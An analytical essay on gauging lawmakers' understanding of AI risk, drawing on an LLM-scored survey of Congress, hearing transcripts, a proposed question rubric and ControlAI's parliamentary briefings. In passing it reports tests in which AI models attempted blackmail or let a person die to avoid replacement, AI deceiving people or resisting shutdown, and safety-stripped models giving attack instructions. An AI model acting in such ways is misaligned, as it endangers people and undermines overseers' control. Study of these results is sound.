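Counts of parliamentary speech describe whole chambers, but voters, lobbyists and campaigners usually want to know about individual legislators. A language model can gather and score legislators' public statements cheaply enough to cover every member of Congress. Another way to judge legislators is to read the questions they ask at hearings, where they sometimes have to respond to unexpected answers.

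### Scoring every member of Congress

A January 2026 project, available in audio on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular), tried to score every member of the US Congress. One language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, searched the web for each member's public statements about AI. Another, GPT-4o, then scored each member on three scales: how "AGI-pilled" they were (slang for taking the prospect of AGI seriously), how concerned they were about existential risk, and how far competition with China drove their views. The project plotted these scores against each member's ideology, using data from GovTrack, a website that tracks Congress.

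Claude found no substantial quotes from 151 members, so the plots cover only the other 380 or so. The author judged roughly 20 members to be AGI-pilled and saw no obvious party split. The published list names ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Bernie Sanders, an independent. The existential-risk scores looked mostly like noise, but most of the members with the highest scores were Democrats.

The quotations make the labels less convincing. The list quotes everyone except Dan Crenshaw, whose entry is only a note that he did a podcast with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk. Of the 20 quotations, only four clearly refer to AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, is on the list for saying that AI would probably be "one of the most consequential technology transformations of the century", but someone who thought AI would never match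 human intelligence could say the same.

The quotation from Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, is the best evidence of understanding, because he gives a reason to worry. He compares the evolution of AI algorithms to that of living organisms, many of which have evolved to deceive. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, also describes a specific danger, that people could use AI to create pandemics, but this is misuse and does not require AGI.

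Burlison probably belonged on the list, although the quotation given for him did not justify including him. The House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), the official record of a September hearing, shows him quoting the mathematician I. J. Good on an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines, and then asking a witness for examples of AI improving itself. Either Claude missed this exchange or the author chose a weaker quotation.

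The hearing also contradicts the project's description of Nancy Mace, the Republican who chaired it, as concerned only about losing a race with China. She raised the possibility that AI could hack "every system, every grid everywhere" at once, and said cyberattacks were among her greatest concerns.

The author checked the published quotations against their sources and looked over some of the scores, which he or she describes as reasonable but noisy. Three further checks would help:

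- **Repeat runs.** The author could run the whole process again, for about $300, to see whether Claude found the same statements and GPT-4o gave the same scores.
- **A human benchmark.** Several people could score a sample of members without seeing GPT-4o's scores.
- **A second judge.** A model from another company could score the same quotations, preferably with names and parties removed.

Without these checks, the lack of a party split is hard to interpret, because random errors in the scores could hide one. If the ideology measure were free of error, the relationship would be:

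observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

Here, reliability is the correlation between the scores from two independent runs. If the true correlation between AGI scores and ideology is 0.4 and the reliability is 0.5, the plot would show a correlation of only about 0.28, which is easy to miss by eye.

Even a perfectly reliable AGI score would not measure understanding, because a well-informed sceptic would probably score low.

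### Why another survey found a party divide

Later in 2026, NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* found a deep divide between the parties. The journalist Anusha Mathur collected statements and bills, and found enough to classify 256 members as generally critical of AI, generally positive or mixed. Nearly 70% of Republicans were positive and nearly 60% of Democrats were critical. In each party, fewer than 15% held the other party's majority view.

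The two results are compatible because the projects measured different things. Mathur's categories depend heavily on whether a member wants to regulate AI. She usually classified members who had sponsored safeguards as critical, and members who had called for deregulation to advance AI as positive. The parties often disagree about regulating business, so this method could show a partisan divide even if Republicans and Democrats agreed on what AI will be able to do.

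Suppose a Republican and a Democrat both expect superintelligence by 2030. The Republican wants to relax the rules on building power stations so that the United States develops it before China does, and the Democrat wants to license AI developers. Both would be AGI-pilled, but Mathur would probably put them in opposite categories.

Other evidence about policy preferences shows a similar divide. *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress*, an analysis by the consultancy Penta Group, scores candidates' attitudes to AI from -100 to +100 and reports a sharp split between the parties. In September 2026, the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that AI companies could slow down by themselves if they wanted to, and that a moratorium would end the country's lead over China. According to WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026), the Democratic leader, Hakeem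 Jeffries, wanted Congress to act immediately to slow things down. Neither leader explained in these remarks how AI might cause a catastrophe.

Similarly, two members could both get the top score on the January project's China scale, which measures their focus on China, and want opposite laws. Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) describes how politicians use the race with China to justify many different plans, including less regulation.

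Mathur emailed every member to ask whether they agreed with her classification, a check the January project lacked. Ten gave interviews and 38 sent statements. Her first version had a dozen more Democrats in the critical category, but she moved them after press staff called and wrote to say that their bosses' views were more nuanced. With 134 Democrats in the database, this cut the share of Democrats in that category by about 9 percentage points.

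Dave Min, a California Democrat, was one of those she moved. At a roundtable in April 2026, he had said he feared that AI would lead to "a revolution on our hands". After Mathur's email, he sent a statement that praised AI's "tremendous innovation" and also mentioned its dangers. His understanding of AI may not have changed between the two statements. Asking members can correct a misreading, but it also lets a press office choose the label.

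### Two hearings, seven weeks apart

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI under the name thezvi, uses a slower method, going through a hearing member by member and commenting on each question. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, he covers the 8 May 2025 session where senators questioned Sam Altman of OpenAI and executives from Microsoft, the chip designer AMD and the data-centre company CoreWeave. He found almost no mentions of catastrophic risks and none of existential risks. Most of the talk was about beating China and avoiding regulation.

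This account is unsuitable for counting anything because Mowshowitz wrote most of it as satire. Only the words in quotation marks are real, and he cut about 80% of the hearing. It still includes two possible exceptions to his claim about existential risks. Senator Tim Sheehy said he was "worried about Terminator and Skynet coming after us", and Senator John Fetterman asked Altman about the singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI starts to improve too fast for anyone to predict what follows. Sheehy was joking and immediately asked how the government could help win the AI race, so Mowshowitz had good reason to ignore him. An exact count would require the official record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025).

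On 25 June, a House committee that studies competition with China held a hearing on AI. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Mowshowitz complains that most of it was still about winning, but he praises several members. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, said that modern AI effectively writes its own rules and would soon do its own research, and asked what line China must not be allowed to cross. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about a test in which Anthropic's model Claude had attempted blackmail. When Jack Clark of Anthropic tried to reassure him, Dunn replied, "I'm not sure I feel a lot better". Transformer was more enthusiastic, writing that the questions came from people who "seem to actually understand the technology".

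The two hearings involved entirely different legislators, so the contrast between them does not show that Congress learned all this in seven weeks. The witnesses were different too, and all four in May worked for companies that sell AI or the equipment to run it. The official transcript of the June hearing, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), shows that witnesses raised loss of control before members began their questions. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, warned that people might lose control of very advanced AI, and Clark described the blackmail test. If senators had heard the same testimony in May, they might have asked similar questions.

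The transcript also includes dramatic language that confuses two risks. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a film clip of what he called "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control", and said that it was a form of AGI. He then warned that China was trying to dominate AGI, "which will inevitably seek to surveil and suppress us". The first risk is that humans lose control of an AI, and the second is that the Chinese government uses an AI it does control.

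Krishnamoorthi may know this. Mowshowitz's post also discussed Krishnamoorthi's remarks on DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and wondered whether he knew that people can run its models on their own computers without sending data to China. A reader who commented on the post had heard congressional staff ask whether models run this way might contain hidden backdoors, and was similarly reluctant to assume that a member with only five minutes to speak did not understand.

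Mowshowitz's own views also affect his judgments. He is very worried about extinction, and after the May hearing he suggested that most of Congress had no interest in "not dying". He might have given more credit to a senator who only sounded frightened than to one who doubted that AI could keep improving itself and asked a sharp question about it. Choosing the criteria before the hearing would reduce this bias.

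### A rubric for questions

Political scientists can already judge parliamentary debates with the Discourse Quality Index, which Marco Steenbergen and three colleagues published in 2003. Coders find each speech that contains a demand for a decision, then score features such as how well the speaker justifies the demand, whether the speaker appeals to the common good, and how respectfully the speaker treats counterarguments. On the justification scale, a demand gets 0 if the speaker gives no reason, 1 if the reason has no clear link to the demand, 2 if there is one complete justification, and 3 if there are two or more.

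The index would need two changes to measure understanding of AI risk. It scores how people argue, not whether they are right, so a legislator could get full marks for an elaborate argument that only conscious machines can resist a shutdown. It also applies to demands, while members at a hearing mostly ask questions. A short rubric for questions could award up to 2 points for each of four things:

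| | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a mechanism | Gives no cause of harm | Gives a cause but skips a major step | Explains how the cause leads to the harm |
| Separates risks | Mixes up risks or leaves the risk unclear | Keeps to one recognisable risk | Distinguishes it from a similar risk |
| Follows up | Ignores the answer | Asks for more detail | Uses the answer to challenge the witness or ask something new |
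| Handles uncertainty | States a disputed claim as fact | Asks whether the claim is true | Asks about the evidence or why experts disagree |

Scorers should record factual errors separately. At the September hearing, the economist Samuel Hammond called 2026 "a pretty aggressive expectation" for the singularity and said he expected something like it this decade. Minutes later, John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, incorrectly said Hammond had predicted it for 2026. Misreporting an answer so soon after it was given is evidence of poor understanding, or at least of inattention.

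A sceptic can score well on this rubric. Hammond said that shortages of computing power, data or energy might slow AI progress even after AI had automated its own research. A legislator who thought the idea was hype could ask which shortage was most likely to stop progress, and then challenge the answer.

In one of the best-known questions of the June hearing, Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked Beall whether "a loss of control by any nation-state, including our own", could create an independent AGI or superintelligence that the whole world would have to deal with.

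- **Mechanism: 1.** She says what might follow from losing control, but not how a state would lose it.
- **Separating risks: 2.** Much of the hearing treated Chinese AI as a weapon in China's hands. She asks about AI that no government directs any longer.
- **Follow-up: 0.** According to Mowshowitz, she asked about two other subjects first and left no time for an answer.
- **Uncertainty: 1.** She asks whether this is possible instead of asserting that it will happen.

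Her total is 4 out of 8. The 0 reflects how she used her five minutes more than what she knows, so a scorer might prefer to report the four scores separately.

At the April 2026 roundtable, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". He scores 1 out of a possible 6. He gets 0 for mechanism and 0 for separating risks, because the destruction could come from rogue AI, an engineered pandemic or a war. He gets 1 for uncertainty because he invited the panel to disagree. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us", though he also wanted the government to fund research on AI safety. Rep. Min's office published a news story about the roundtable, not a transcript, so we can't tell from it whether Crane followed up.

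Crane's question was still useful, because a short, open question can draw more out of a panel than a complicated one. His question also suggests that he was worried, but it gives little evidence about what he understands. At the September hearing, he had asked about jobs in the trades, foreign bots and sensible regulation, but not about destruction, so he may have become more concerned after that.

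Scoring a single session can be very misleading. McGuire had misreported Hammond's forecast, but at the April roundtable he worried that AI might stop US forces from taking lethal action because it had concluded that the action was immoral. That would earn 2 points for mechanism, since he explained how a model's values could conflict with its orders. The scenario would be a malfunction, and would become a loss of control only if people could not readily override the system. Burlison quoted Good on the intelligence explosion in September, but in April he asked what congressional districts should do to attract AI companies.

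Follow-up questions can reveal what a legislator took from an answer. In September, Mace asked Hammond what the singularity was, when he expected it, what it would take to get there and what worried him most about it. He said his main worry was that people might lose control of either the AI systems themselves or the spread of powerful abilities. Mace responded with her example of AI hacking every grid. This is a serious risk, but she had picked up only his point about the spread of powerful abilities and missed the one about losing control of the AI systems. She would get credit for following up, but less for distinguishing between the risks.

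### Whose question is it?

Tokuda was partly summarising Beall's testimony, so he deserves some of the credit. In his opening statement, Beall had warned of loss of control and of a crisis if a hostile nation developed superintelligence. Tokuda combined these ideas and added that the United States might lose control too. A scorer could allow for prompting by awarding points only for what a question adds to the testimony. Tokuda would probably still keep her 2 points for separating risks.

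The addition might not be hers, however, because an aide could have prepared the question from Beall's written statement. In September, Mace reminded the witnesses that her subcommittee had read their written statements.

Krishnamoorthi was unusually open about his sources. His staff had asked Claude and DeepSeek to write a blog post promoting eating disorders, and he showed the committee that only DeepSeek had complied. He then asked Clark whether Claude could guess what somebody had left out of a diary, a question he said was based on what Clark had told him at an earlier meeting.

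Krishnamoorthi also asked about an experiment in which an AI, Alex, could let a human, Kyle, die to avoid being replaced. Clark said that Anthropic put its models in extreme situations, and that they "sometimes" took actions that the company then needed to study. "So the answer is yes", said Krishnamoorthi. He would do better on mechanism than on uncertainty, because he described a real result but was less interested in how often it happened or how artificial the test was.

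The question may even come from a chatbot. A Republican aide told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that his subcommittee had used AI to suggest hearing witnesses and help generate questions for members. A chatbot can easily write an opening question that earns 2 points for mechanism. An unplanned follow-up is harder to script, so it probably has a higher likelihood ratio.

A follow-up that looks unplanned may have been prepared. When Hammond mentioned AlphaEvolve, a Google system that writes algorithms, Burlison immediately submitted an article about it for the record. He must have had the article ready, which is good evidence that he or an aide had researched the subject. But he then compared AI to the tractor, which made farmers more productive, and argued that AI would still need the individual at the centre.

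That is hard to reconcile with the passage from Good that he had just read out, in which machines leave human intelligence "far behind". Someone who had understood the passage might have asked Hammond whether the tractor comparison would still hold. Burlison's version also ended before the part about loss of control, Good's condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He may never have seen that condition, because people often quote the passage without it.

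### Does technical training help?

According to the January project, members of Congress who know the technology fear it. Three of the members it lists as strongest on AI safety have technical backgrounds. Foster is a physicist who worked with neural networks in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a computer science degree from Stanford, and Don Beyer enrolled in a master's degree in machine learning in his seventies.

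Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, does not fit this claim well. The Independent's *A Congressman wanted to understand AI* reports that he has a master's degree in artificial intelligence and chaired the House's AI task force. He is not on the project's list of roughly 20 members. Starting with worried members and then looking up their degrees will miss people like him. A fairer test would start with every member who has technical training and compare them with colleagues on the same committees.

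Training may not have caused the worry, either. Foster says he has become much more worried over the last five years, decades after he first worked with neural networks. Beyer enrolled because Congress was facing questions about regulating AI, so he was interested before he was trained. When The Independent published its article, he was already taking classes, and he described himself as "an AI optimist". He also spoke of "deeper existential risks", but the article's examples of risks are job losses, biased results and deepfakes.

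The January project presents another of Beyer's remarks as evidence that he thinks critically about AI risk. In it, he complains about people in the industry who say that AGI is very far away or that "we can always unplug it", and says he does not want to be calmed down by people who fail to take the risk seriously. Knowing these two common objections shows more understanding than repeating a warning would. But he doesn't explain why unplugging might fail, so the remark is stronger evidence of concern than of understanding.

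Training might make legislators more modest. In 2023, Fox News' *Members of Congress grade their understanding of AI from one to 10* asked several of them to rate themselves. Lieu, who has a computer science degree, gave himself about a five and said there was a lot he didn't know. Mace gave herself "eight or nine". Someone using these ratings to choose a member to brief their colleagues would have picked Mace.

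Experience of using AI is easier to gain than a degree. *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026) reports critics' view that politicians who don't use AI cannot grasp how quickly it is changing. According to a summary in Digi24's *Cine vrea să reglementeze IA în Statele Unite*, more than 20 members of Congress and governors said they did not use AI or hardly ever had, including Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee. Regular use probably does help people notice how fast AI is improving and how it fails. Senator Tim Kaine said the only AI tool he used summarised long email conversations and was often wrong. But using that tool would not teach him whether an AI system might resist a shutdown.

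The hearings give little evidence about whether trained legislators ask better questions. Foster, Lieu, Beyer and Obernolte did not take part in the June or September sessions. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who had advised the Obama White House on technology policy, took part in September and spent his turn on job losses. When Hammond suggested deregulating parts of the labour market, Subramanyam asked what he meant and got a specific answer about occupational licensing. A scorer who looked only for loss of control would have missed this good follow-up about one of AI's wider effects on society.

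## Private briefings and signed statements

At a hearing, a legislator has a few minutes to speak in front of an audience, and often uses a prepared question. In a private meeting with a campaigner, a politician has more time and can ask questions that would be embarrassing in public. Campaigners therefore learn things that no transcript records. But their accounts may be biased, because most of them want the politician to act afterwards, and some rely on donors who like to hear that the meetings went well.

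### ControlAI's 140 briefings

The most detailed account comes from ControlAI, which wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Leticia García Martínez leads its work with UK parliamentarians and gave 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, usually with a colleague. García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that 126 were with parliamentarians themselves and 14 were only with staff. MPs made up 42% of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22%. ControlAI started with no contacts in Parliament and relied heavily on writing to politicians it didn't know.

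An earlier post, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, covers roughly the first 70 politicians, up to mid-May 2025. In it, García Martínez estimates that 80–85% were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasionally using chatbots for basic tasks. Their staff knew slightly more, but an MP typically has three to five staffers, many of whom spend their time on constituents' problems. One person told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!"

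She also describes specific mistakes. One parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop any AI system that posed unacceptable risks. Some people thought a system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers. Parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that when AI systems deceive people or resist shutdown, no engineer has programmed them to do so.

These mistakes are better evidence than the percentage, which is one person's impression and partly measures how much politicians use AI. A politician has little reason to pretend to trust company boards, and her remark shows which step in the argument she had not thought about. Asking her in a poll whether she understood AI's implications would not have revealed this.

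As with the polls, the politicians who took part may not have been typical. Those who already knew a lot about AI might have declined a 45-minute introduction, which would make Parliament look less informed than it is. Her impression does fit Appraise's 2023 poll, in which only 23% of MPs felt they understood AI's implications.

ControlAI benefits from reporting that politicians know little about AI risk, which is a reason to fund more briefings, and that they learn quickly, which suggests that briefings work. Andrea (2026) makes both points in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, which ends by inviting donors to get in touch. Andrea writes that staff often meet lawmakers who had never heard of the risks of superintelligence "and walk out with them supporting our campaign".

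A briefer who wants support may also mistake an informed objection for an obstacle. Some politicians told García Martínez that governments had failed to remove even the most harmful videos from the internet, and so could hardly manage something as powerful as AI. She describes these politicians as "defeatist", but they raised a reasonable doubt about what a law would achieve, and assessing that is the fourth part of the definition of understanding.

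### What a signature shows

ControlAI asks the politicians it briefs to support a short statement. The statement says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It adds that specialised AI brings benefits but that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and that the UK can deal with the risks by delivering on its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

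The first staff and MPs to see the statement warned García Martínez that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". About one in three of the politicians she met in the first phase signed it, and over 100 had signed by February 2026. She describes a public stance as a "verifiable signal" that politicians understand the issue, care about it and want other people to know this.

Anyone can verify that a name is on the list. A signature is good evidence that the politician wants others to know her position, decent evidence that she cares, and much weaker evidence that she understands. The only sentence about extinction describes what experts have said, and a peer who thought they were wrong could still agree that they had said it. ControlAI (2025) nevertheless announced that its 90th supporter, Lord Goldsmith, was "acknowledging the extinction threat posed by AI". The sentence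 about security commits signers to a view, but it doesn't mention how superintelligence would do the damage. The last sentence also gives politicians reasons to sign that have little to do with superintelligence. A government backbencher can support her party's promise, and an opposition member can draw attention to the government's failure to keep it.

García Martínez builds her pitch around the experts, so politicians who sign may be deferring to them. She advises against opening with "AI poses an extinction risk", since the politician will ask how and a campaigner lacks the authority to answer convincingly. Instead, she presents the experts' statement and watches the politician read the list of people who signed it. Some have remarked, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." She then explains why these people are worried, but by then a politician could already have decided to sign. Lupia and McCubbins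 argue that deferring to experts can be sensible, but a politician can do so without knowing why the experts are worried.

Politicians may also sign out of courtesy. García Martínez warns that parliamentarians are too polite to tell a visitor that a meeting was a waste of time, so she sensibly judges meetings by what politicians do afterwards. But signing can also be polite, especially when the visitor has just spent 45 minutes answering basic questions, and it takes very little work. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* asks MPs and peers who want to appear as supporters to send "a quick email".

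The first signers took more of a risk than later ones. When the campaign began, only one sitting legislator in the world, the US representative Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on AI extinction risk, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* A British MP who signed that winter might have expected ridicule, so her signature is stronger evidence of conviction than the hundredth, though not necessarily stronger evidence that she could explain the extinction risk from AI.

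About half of the UK lawmakers whom ControlAI briefs go on to support the campaign, according to Andrea. That figure does not show how well a signature distinguishes politicians who understand the risk from those who do not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of politicians understand the risk after a briefing. If 90% of those who understand it sign, along with 31% of the others, about 49% sign overall, and 55% of the signers understand the risk. If the two signing rates are instead 60% and 44%, about 49% still sign overall, but only 37% of the signers understand the risk.

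Some of the politicians who declined to sign may have followed the whole argument and concluded that superintelligence was too far away to regulate. ControlAI's count of supporters doesn't distinguish them from politicians who didn't pay attention during the briefing.

### Growth after the first 50 names

García Martínez says the first few supporters were the hardest to recruit, and that the number then grew steadily from about 10 to between 40 and 50. After that, supporters began introducing her to colleagues, more constituents wrote to their MPs, and recruiting became easier. She wrote in early 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster".

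The published totals only partly support this. If one in three of the first 70 politicians signed, ControlAI had roughly 24 supporters by mid-May 2025. It had 90 on 11 November 2025, and lgonza counts 125 on 5 May 2026. That gives these approximate rates:

- December 2024 to mid-May 2025: 4 new supporters a month
- Mid-May to 11 November 2025: 11 a month
- 11 November 2025 to 5 May 2026: 6 a month

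Recruitment sped up in 2025, then slowed by almost half. ControlAI may have run out of easy recruits, or its staff may have spent more time helping existing supporters with debates and amendments. García Martínez may also have been thinking of speeches and questions about superintelligence, which did become more common that winter.

Some of the later supporters probably never had a briefing. According to lgonza, ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings by May 2026, and 48.5% of politicians who were not already supporters signed after one. If each meeting involved one politician, that would account for about 78 of the 125 signatures. Most of the other 47 or so supporters presumably signed by email or before their meeting started, and lgonza excludes both groups from the 48.5%. They may have read about the subject elsewhere, but ControlAI can hardly know whether they understood it.

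The politicians ControlAI briefed also became more likely to sign. The overall rate rose from one in three to nearly one in two, so about 60% of those briefed after mid-May 2025 must have signed, unless some who had declined earlier changed their minds. ControlAI had improved its explanations by then, but it also had dozens more signatories to show people. García Martínez writes that MPs found it easier to get involved once they saw trusted colleagues doing so. Colleagues may have passed on understanding or only a willingness to sign, and the totals would look the same either way.

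lgonza also compares the campaign with eight others in Britain and finds it among the fastest. For example, Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, took about five and a half years to win 246 parliamentarians. The post declares a conflict of interest, because its writers belong to a group that works with ControlAI and they let ControlAI comment on a draft. Even if the comparison is fair, fast recruitment could mean that ControlAI explains the risk well or that its statement is easy to sign.

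### How to tell why they signed

ControlAI could test these explanations with small changes to its campaign. It could leave the list of famous names out of a random half of its briefings. If far fewer politicians signed after those briefings, many of the usual signatures probably come from deference. It could do the same with the list of parliamentary supporters to measure the influence of colleagues. To test for courtesy, it could ask some politicians to reply by email a week later, when it is easier to say no.

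Someone could also check on supporters after a year. A name still on the list would prove little, because removing it requires an awkward email. A better check would be to ask supporters to sign again from scratch, or to telephone them and ask how AI might escape human control and what binding regulation would fail to prevent. The interviewer should put the same questions to politicians who had a briefing and declined to sign. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister in September 2026 to back a ban, so one could also count how many of ControlAI's supporters were willing to make that stronger demand.

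A later speech is better evidence if nobody prompted it, but that is hard to establish for these supporters. ControlAI says it advises on legislation, amendments and debates, and two peers thanked it for help in the speeches described earlier. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, Ahmed (2026) describes Luciana Berger, the peer who asked when the government expected superintelligence, as "leading the charge" through ControlAI. That level of involvement is strong evidence of concern, but it makes her speeches less independent of the campaign.

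García Martínez wants politicians to be able to justify their support in their own words, so in the briefings she also gives them memorable lines such as "AI is grown, not built". This means that developers train a system on data instead of writing its behaviour line by line. Repeating the line doesn't show whether a politician understands it, but using it to explain why a court order could not simply make a company delete one dangerous ability from a model probably would.

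Some politicians have argued the case at length. Des Browne, a peer whom ControlAI lists as a supporter, wrote a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI. He argues that no state has an interest in anyone developing uncontrollable technology, because it would strip every state of its sovereignty (Browne, 2026). This argument isn't in the statement, so the commentary is better evidence of understanding than his signature. But Miotti, ControlAI's head, makes a similar argument in his September 2026 article *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, warning that swarms of AI systems could overpower governments and undermine "the sovereignty of every nation". Browne and ControlAI may have thought of the argument separately, or either may have got it from the other.

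Lord Hunt, who opened the Lords debate on a moratorium, also made his case in print, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. He cites warnings from the heads of two AI companies, MI5 and the UK's AI Security Institute, much as ControlAI's pitch does. He also argues that a country winning an AI arms race should want to stop because it could lose control of its own military systems as it builds more AI into them. An interviewer testing his understanding should start with that argument, because he could not answer questions about it just by naming more experts.

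### Accounts from Washington

Briefers in the United States meet more aides than members of Congress. Over about nine months, ControlAI met with 18 members and with staff from more than 90 offices, according to lgonza. Its American meetings therefore provide more evidence of what staff know than of what members know.

García Martínez quotes at length from an American advocate who posts under the name Mass_Driver. In December 2024, Mass_Driver met with at least five congressional offices that were very surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws don't cover AI developers. In February 2025, a member of the House did not know that people cannot readily interpret how a large language model works. Two months later, the director of a district office asked for material to help explain what a data centre is.

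Mass_Driver tells these stories to argue that people who work on AI governance should do more advocacy and less research. Five surprised offices would be more alarming out of six than out of sixty. Many AI researchers probably couldn't describe whistleblower law either, and the district director may have wanted a leaflet for constituents. The member of the House is the most informative example, because someone who thinks engineers can read a model's reasoning like ordinary code will probably overestimate how easily they can find and fix a dangerous goal.

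Other briefers have shown politicians the danger directly. On 22 April 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee invited all House members to a closed demonstration of AI models without safeguards. Researchers from NCITE, a counterterrorism centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, let members type in their own requests. Some of the models, whose refusals of dangerous requests had been disabled, gave detailed answers to questions about violent attacks. The committee's *ICYMI—Politico* (2026) reprints Politico's report, which quotes four members, all Republicans.

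Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the committee, said that a model took less than three seconds to give him instructions for committing a crime against a member of Congress. Gabe Evans of Colorado said that the models answered every such question. Neither remark addresses whether the answers would have worked, or whether a criminal could have found the same information with a search engine. Andy Ogles of Tennessee came closer to explaining a mechanism when he said that most of the tools were easy to get, which "just increases the probability that the wrong person gets their hands on this". A reporter could have asked him what a law on AI developers would do about models that people have already downloaded.

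The demonstration was about misuse, so a member could have learned a lot from it and still known nothing about loss of control. NCITE (2026) quotes a researcher who could not think of a more impactful experience in his 20-year career, but it reports no test of what the members learned. NCITE researchers gave another demonstration on Capitol Hill in September (NCITE, 2026), which would have been a good opportunity to ask members who had come in April what they remembered.

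Later that month, Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a private briefing by Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, names the physicist Max Tegmark and the researcher Ajeya Cotra as the other speakers. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, had announced the event as bipartisan, but nearly everyone who came was a Democrat. John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican, according to SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026), a Korean report based on NBC's coverage.

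The low Republican turnout is weak evidence of what Republicans understand, since some may have stayed away because of the host. García Martínez found that British politicians' backgrounds, such as experience of computer science or environmental policy, made more difference to meetings than their party did, despite expecting meetings with different parties to feel different. Party loyalty may matter less in a private meeting in a politician's own office than at an event organised by a well-known opponent.

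HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that nobody kept an official record of the Hinton briefing and that public accounts come from participants who spoke to journalists. Hinton told reporters that Congress had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to act, and that AI was now designing better AI, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). SBS reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren spoke afterwards of the last few minutes in which people could meaningfully control agents that had started to copy themselves. AI that copies itself is different from AI that designs better AI, so Warren may have confused the two, or another speaker may have talked about copying.

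Kennedy said that if there were even a 1% chance of AI becoming a superior, independent species, people would have to take it seriously, and that Congress was not ready to try for a global solution. This is better evidence of understanding than Warren's remark because he gave a reason to act even if catastrophe is unlikely, though he did not explain how AI would become such a species. Without a transcript, we can't tell whether he worked out the argument himself or was repeating what he had just heard.

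In 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, invited all 100 senators to a series of private briefings on AI. Inviting everyone draws a broader audience than inviting only those who seem interested, though senators could still stay away. Nobody appears to have published a test of what the senators knew before or after the briefings.

Training courses give people more time to learn. Stanford HAI's *HAI Policy Boot Camp* (2022) describes a three-day course in August 2022 for 25 congressional aides from both parties. The sessions covered work, privacy, deepfakes, climate, healthcare, competition from China and large AI models, but the article doesn't mention loss of control or any test at the end. Some of the teaching will have dated. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson told the aides that his study of hundreds of jobs had found none in which machine learning could do every task. An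 aide who still relied on that finding in 2026 would be recalling the course accurately but might be wrong about the latest systems.

### The briefers who have not published

Each briefer finds politicians uninformed about the subject of the briefing. ControlAI meets politicians who had never heard of the risks of superintelligence, and NCITE shows them models without safeguards. Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford HAI, told aides on its course that people who don't work directly with AI find it hard to separate "the hype or gloom from what's really going on". These descriptions could all be accurate, even of the same politician.

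When politicians choose the subject, they raise other risks. At the April 2026 roundtable, Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, was concerned about AI's energy use, its effects on the climate and its use in the war with Iran, according to Rep. Min's office. Someone who briefed her on superintelligence might never discover what she knows about these subjects.

Industry lobbyists could add a great deal to this picture because they meet so many politicians. lgonza counts at least 530 AI-related meetings between UK ministers and the AI industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, but about one with ControlAI. No comparable figure exists for MPs, who do not have to disclose their meetings. However, several MPs and staff told García Martínez that technology firms often lobby them about AI's benefits. Companies also give briefings on AI's dangers. OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the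 House Homeland Security Committee's staff about the cyber abilities of their new models, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). Nextgov/FCW (2026) reports that the general who leads the National Security Agency also briefed the two most senior members of the Senate Intelligence Committee on one of these models, Anthropic's Mythos.

Neither industry lobbyists nor people who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe appear to have published an account like García Martínez's. Lobbyists have good reasons to keep quiet, since politicians they called ignorant might not invite them back. Without such accounts, nobody can yet say whether either group would describe the same politicians differently. After meeting a politician who supports ControlAI, a sceptic might conclude that a one-sided pitch had frightened the politician, while ControlAI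 would say that the politician had come to understand the problem.

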